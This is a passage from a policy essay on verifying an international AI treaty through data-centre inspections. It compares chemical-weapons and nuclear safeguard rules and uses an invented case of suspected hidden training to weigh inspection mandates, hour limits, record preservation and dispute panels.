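For now, a narrow mandate is well suited to counting chips but not to showing what they did. Better instruments may eventually make it more useful. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses counters already built into the chips to distinguish training from other work, and tests the method against deceptive operators. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current supplied to a chip, including when training is hidden within declared serving (running finished models for users).

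### The case for a broad mandate or permanent presence

One argument for broad access, made in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that physical inspections and other access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. *An International Agreement* would use inspectors this way at first, then reduce inspections as chips gained tamper-resistant monitoring. It expects such chips to take another two to five years to develop.

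Being in the building is not enough, however, because a rack training a model looks much like one serving users. The cameras proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would mainly ensure that nobody removed, added or modified chips. This would help keep the inventory accurate, but inspectors would still need records or measurements to know what the chips were doing.

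Supporters also argue that the stakes justify the burden. *An International Agreement* considers even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and accepts leaks and costs to industry in order to prevent it. People who think the danger is smaller will weigh these drawbacks differently. Baker and colleagues, who also take extreme risks seriously, warn that verification without enough restraint could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. A leak could also spread the dangerous abilities that the treaty was meant to contain.

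*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as feasible today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, each working 220 eight-hour days a year, or 1,100 working days a year between them. Two such round-the-clock posts would use about as much labour as all 200 of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2024, which took 2,223 inspector days.

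Inspectors who work at a company for years may also become too close to it. They may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to embarrass people they see every day. Gyges made a similar criticism of METR, citing its social ties to AI companies. Rotating inspectors would help, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires each state to accept enough inspectors to allow this. But new inspectors take time to learn how a site works, and frequent rotation would lose some of the knowledge that justifies a permanent post.

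Private conversations with staff could provide a check on both the host and the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long the meeting took. This arrangement would not require a permanent presence at the data centre, but it would be a significant change from chemical inspections, where officials of the inspected state attend every interview.

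The Convention provides for a continuous inspector presence at facilities that destroy chemical weapons and sometimes at former weapons factories, but not at commercial chemical plants. When a state converts a chemical weapons factory to peaceful use and cannot agree with the Executive Council on how to verify the work, inspectors stay on site and monitor it continuously with instruments (Part V, paragraph 83, in the text published by the OPCW). For ten years after the conversion, they have unimpeded access at any time. An AI treaty could likewise station inspectors only in exceptional cases, such as at sites with a past violation or where the two sides cannot agree on a less intrusive arrangement.

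### One request under three sets of rules

Suppose a treaty lets data centres serve finished models but bans training above 10^24 operations. A site declares that it only serves finished models. It has two halls, each with 10,000 H100 chips. The inspectors' mandate is to count the chips in Hall A, the main serving hall, and to confirm that nobody at the site has done banned training. The site and the working times below are invented.

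Electricity readings show that power use in Hall A rises and falls with its users' day. Hall B, which the company describes as spare capacity, ran close to full power for three days in August without a dip at night. That amounts to 720,000 chip-hours, enough for two banned runs. The company says it was translating a large archive for a customer.

The inspectors ask for Hall B's job records for August. The escort objects that the mandate focuses on Hall A and that the records list customers and an unreleased model. The team leader replies that the declaration covers the whole site and that three days of steady power use could indicate training.

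#### Under the Schedule 2 rule

At a Schedule 2 site, the state must provide appropriate records and grant access to other areas to clear up an ambiguity, but the company may still protect its secrets. At an AI facility, the company spends two hours agreeing with the inspectors on what to hide and four hours preparing the records. These show each job's start, end, number of chips and type of work. The inspectors need another four hours to read them.

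The records alone don't prove much, because the company wrote them. The inspectors choose some pages of the archive at random, have the declared model translate them again, and compare the results. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why a model may give different answers to the same input, including random choices and rounding, and consider all of them fixable. The company would need to have saved the settings it used in August. The inspectors also measure the computing needed per page, to see whether translating the whole archive could account for 720,000 chip-hours.

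This test takes six hours, bringing the total to 16 of the 32 working hours available in a 96-hour inspection. If the results match, the report describes the question and how the team resolved it. If the company cannot account for the computing, the report records an uncertainty.

#### Under the rule for lower-risk sites

With a 24-hour limit, the team has eight working hours. Two pairs of inspectors spend five of those hours checking a sample of the chip inventory in Hall A. The escort lets the inspectors look into Hall B from the door but, as the rule allows, refuses to release the records. A photograph shows rows of servers but does not settle the question.

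The state still has to clear up the ambiguity, but a written statement about the archive only repeats what the company has already said. The inspectors note the refusal in their report and record an uncertainty about banned training, because ruling out such training was one of the visit's aims. If the mandate had covered only the chip count, they might have had nothing to record except that the inventory was accurate.

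#### With resident examiners

Resident examiners work at the site all year and can read the job records of both halls. They notice the archive job on its first morning, ask the engineer in charge about it, and watch part of it run. They settle the question in an hour or two, and it may never appear in a formal report. They should at least log it, so that their successors and headquarters can see what they accepted and why.

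Two examiners working normal office hours would together spend about 440 working days a year at the site, 24 times as many as an average Schedule 2 inspection takes. But a banned run could start at six on a Friday evening and finish at ten on Saturday night, before they returned on Monday. They would have to find it in the records, as a visiting team would.

| | Schedule 2 rule | Rule for lower-risk sites | Resident examiners |
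|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Hall B, edited job records, a repeated sample of the work | Hall B from the door | Both halls and their job records |
| Time spent on the question | 16 working hours | Up to 3 working hours | 1 to 2 hours, plus the cost of a permanent post |
| Report if the job was harmless | Question resolved | Uncertainty | Perhaps only a log entry |
| Report if the company trained a banned model | Uncertainty or evidence of a breach | Uncertainty | Probably evidence of a breach |

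Under the weaker rule, an innocent company and a guilty one get the same entry. Under the Schedule 2 rule, the inspection team can distinguish between them because it has the records and enough time to test them. Resident examiners get the answer sooner, but most of their advantage comes from access to the records, which a treaty could also give visiting inspectors.

### Setting the hours

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets inspection hours by class of site, which is simple and predictable but doesn't fit AI checks well. The number of random chip checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, and a disputed job can take days to reconstruct even at a small one. It would make more sense to set hours for each task in the mandate, such as ten for the inventory and sixteen for testing one large job.

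Companies would still want to know in advance the most inspection they could face. Nuclear safeguards offer a useful model because they limit the total inspection effort at each facility per year, measured in inspector-days of up to eight hours each. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For a facility with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the limit is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is greater, where E is the amount of nuclear material, weighted by type and enrichment. Above 450 inspector-days, quadrupling the material doubles the limit.

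An AI treaty could use the number of chips in the same way. If a site with 10,000 chips could receive 20 inspector-days a year, one with a million would receive 200. The agency could spend these days on several short visits or one long one, depending on what it found. A state could object, as the nuclear rules allow, if the agency concentrated too much effort on one site.

### When the host refuses more time

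An AI treaty could make refusing an extension less useful to a dishonest host by requiring the host to preserve the evidence. Before leaving, the inspectors could have the company seal a copy of the disputed records on site, and they could take away a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from that copy. The code would not reveal what the records contain, but a later team could use it to check whether anyone had changed them.

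The Convention has a modest precedent for keeping records for later inspections. At facilities under its strictest monitoring, the Secretariat may keep a sealed container of photographs, plans and other information. Digital records take up much less space, and Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a large model processes would add around 0.01 per cent to the cost of running it.

Privacy is a bigger problem than storage costs. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for as little as a few days, which could be too short for occasional inspections. Under the treaty, companies could keep job records until the next visit and delete customers' prompts sooner, because a list of start times and chip numbers reveals much less than the conversations.

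The treaty must also specify what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues note that uncooperative behaviour could count as a procedural violation, or even create a presumption that the state has broken the main rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be too harsh for a refusal to extend a visit by one afternoon, since the company may have no staff available. It would be more reasonable if the state also refused to preserve the records, because the state would then be preventing inspectors from ever answering the question.

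### Who rules on relevance

Nobody at a chemical plant can settle a dispute over relevance, but at an AI facility, digital evidence would make it easier for an outsider to settle one remotely. A small panel chosen in advance could look at Hall B's power readings, hear both sides by video and decide the same day whether the inspectors need the job records. States would have to agree to accept the panel's rulings, which may be the hardest part. Without that agreement, the panel could still attach its opinion to the inspection report.

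Software could avoid some disputes by answering a narrow question, here whether any job in Hall B exceeded the training limit, without showing inspectors the records. Baker and colleagues propose that such software normally give only a yes-or-no answer, since even a few kilobytes of output could reveal algorithms or small amounts of data. The answer would be reliable only if the records going into the software were accurate, so inspectors would still need to verify some of them independently.

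After a false alarm, an honest company might also have to reveal the job that triggered it to clear itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the company could show a different, harmless job that triggers the same alarm. This would prove that the test can be wrong, but not that it was wrong about the original job. The panel could then let one inspector examine the original job under strict conditions.

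### Grading unanswered questions

An AI inspection report should distinguish, as chemical inspection reports do, between small errors, serious errors and points that inspectors could not confirm, because a mistyped serial number needs a different response from three unexplained days of computing.

An advantage of computing is that inspectors can partly judge how serious a gap in the records is by its size. In the earlier example, one banned run would take about 280,000 chip-hours on H100 chips. If the company cannot explain 2,000 chip-hours, the inspectors could ask it in their report to correct its next declaration. If it cannot explain 300,000, they should record an uncertainty. They would have to lower these figures for newer chips, which do more computing per hour.

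Fixed thresholds would tempt a cheating company to divide its work into smaller pieces. Ten unexplained gaps of 30,000 chip-hours would together be enough for a banned run. The agency would therefore have to add up gaps across halls, sites and visits, even when each gap was too small to matter by itself.

Many questions about safeguards cannot be measured in a comparable unit. If a developer refuses to show how its monitoring system failed, the seriousness of the refusal depends on what the failure might reveal, and inspectors would have to explain their grade in words.

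### Who reads the report

The inspected state needs to see the full report to correct mistakes and answer questions. Other governments need enough information to judge whether the treaty is working, but they don't need customers' names or descriptions of unreleased models. A shorter version for them could list the checks performed, the access refused and the grade of each open question.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 nuclear verification tools with possible AI equivalents. Krawec proposes that companies submit hardware inventories confidentially to a central authority, because they may be more willing to take part if their information stays private. But Krawec rates this as hard to achieve at present, because no authority exists with the power to demand the inventories.

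Confidentiality should not prevent the public from learning how inspections work in general. The agency could publish yearly totals of refused extensions, disputes over relevance and unresolved questions. The OPCW does not publish such totals for extensions. These figures would reveal little about individual companies if enough sites were inspected. With only a handful of large data centres, even a total could identify a particular site, and the agency might have to combine several years of figures.

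### What should widen an inspection

Nuclear safeguards offer an alternative to one fixed mandate for every visit. In the 1990s, the IAEA wanted better assurance that states had no undeclared nuclear activities. Its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, after negotiations over how to balance the agency's need for information and access against states' legitimate interests. States that accept the protocol allow *complementary access* in addition to routine inspections.

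Laura Rockwood helped to create the new rules as an IAEA lawyer. In training material from PNNL, a US national laboratory, she explained that the rules were meant to resolve questions "at a technical level as opposed to a political level". Inspectors could ask for more access without first accusing a state of cheating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, only a member state can request a challenge inspection.

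The IAEA may request access selectively anywhere on a declared nuclear site to check for undeclared material and activities. At some other places, such as a research laboratory with no nuclear material, it may request access only to resolve a question about the state's information or an inconsistency in it. The agency must let the state explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It gives at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already at the site.

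The state may protect commercial secrets only in ways that still let inspectors obtain credible assurance. If it cannot admit them to a laboratory of this kind, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means without delay.

Under similar rules, the AI inspectors could enter Hall B on two hours' notice because it is part of the declared site. If the job records then pointed to a developer's office in another city, the inspectors would have to state the inconsistency and give the company a chance to explain it before going there. The nuclear rules for looking around a declared site do not list records among the things inspectors may examine. An AI version would have to add them, or the inspectors might learn little from their quick access to Hall B.

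An inspector's question should come from comparing evidence, not just from curiosity. Krawec describes how the IAEA compares states' reports with its own inspection results and other information, such as news reports and trade data. An AI agency could compare power readings, chip inventories and declared work in the same way. *An International Agreement* would have states update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of transfers, which would let the agency find some inconsistencies without waiting for a visit.

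Baker and colleagues propose increasingly strong responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or activity more closely, and then use more intrusive methods, perhaps including direct inspection of the code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI clusters while the investigation continued.

Closing Hall B for a week would cost about $3.4 million in lost computing at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in their estimates. A false alarm could therefore cost an honest company far more than the inspection would. The treaty could let inspectors widen their questions themselves, but require approval from several states for a shutdown and compensation for the company if it had done nothing wrong.
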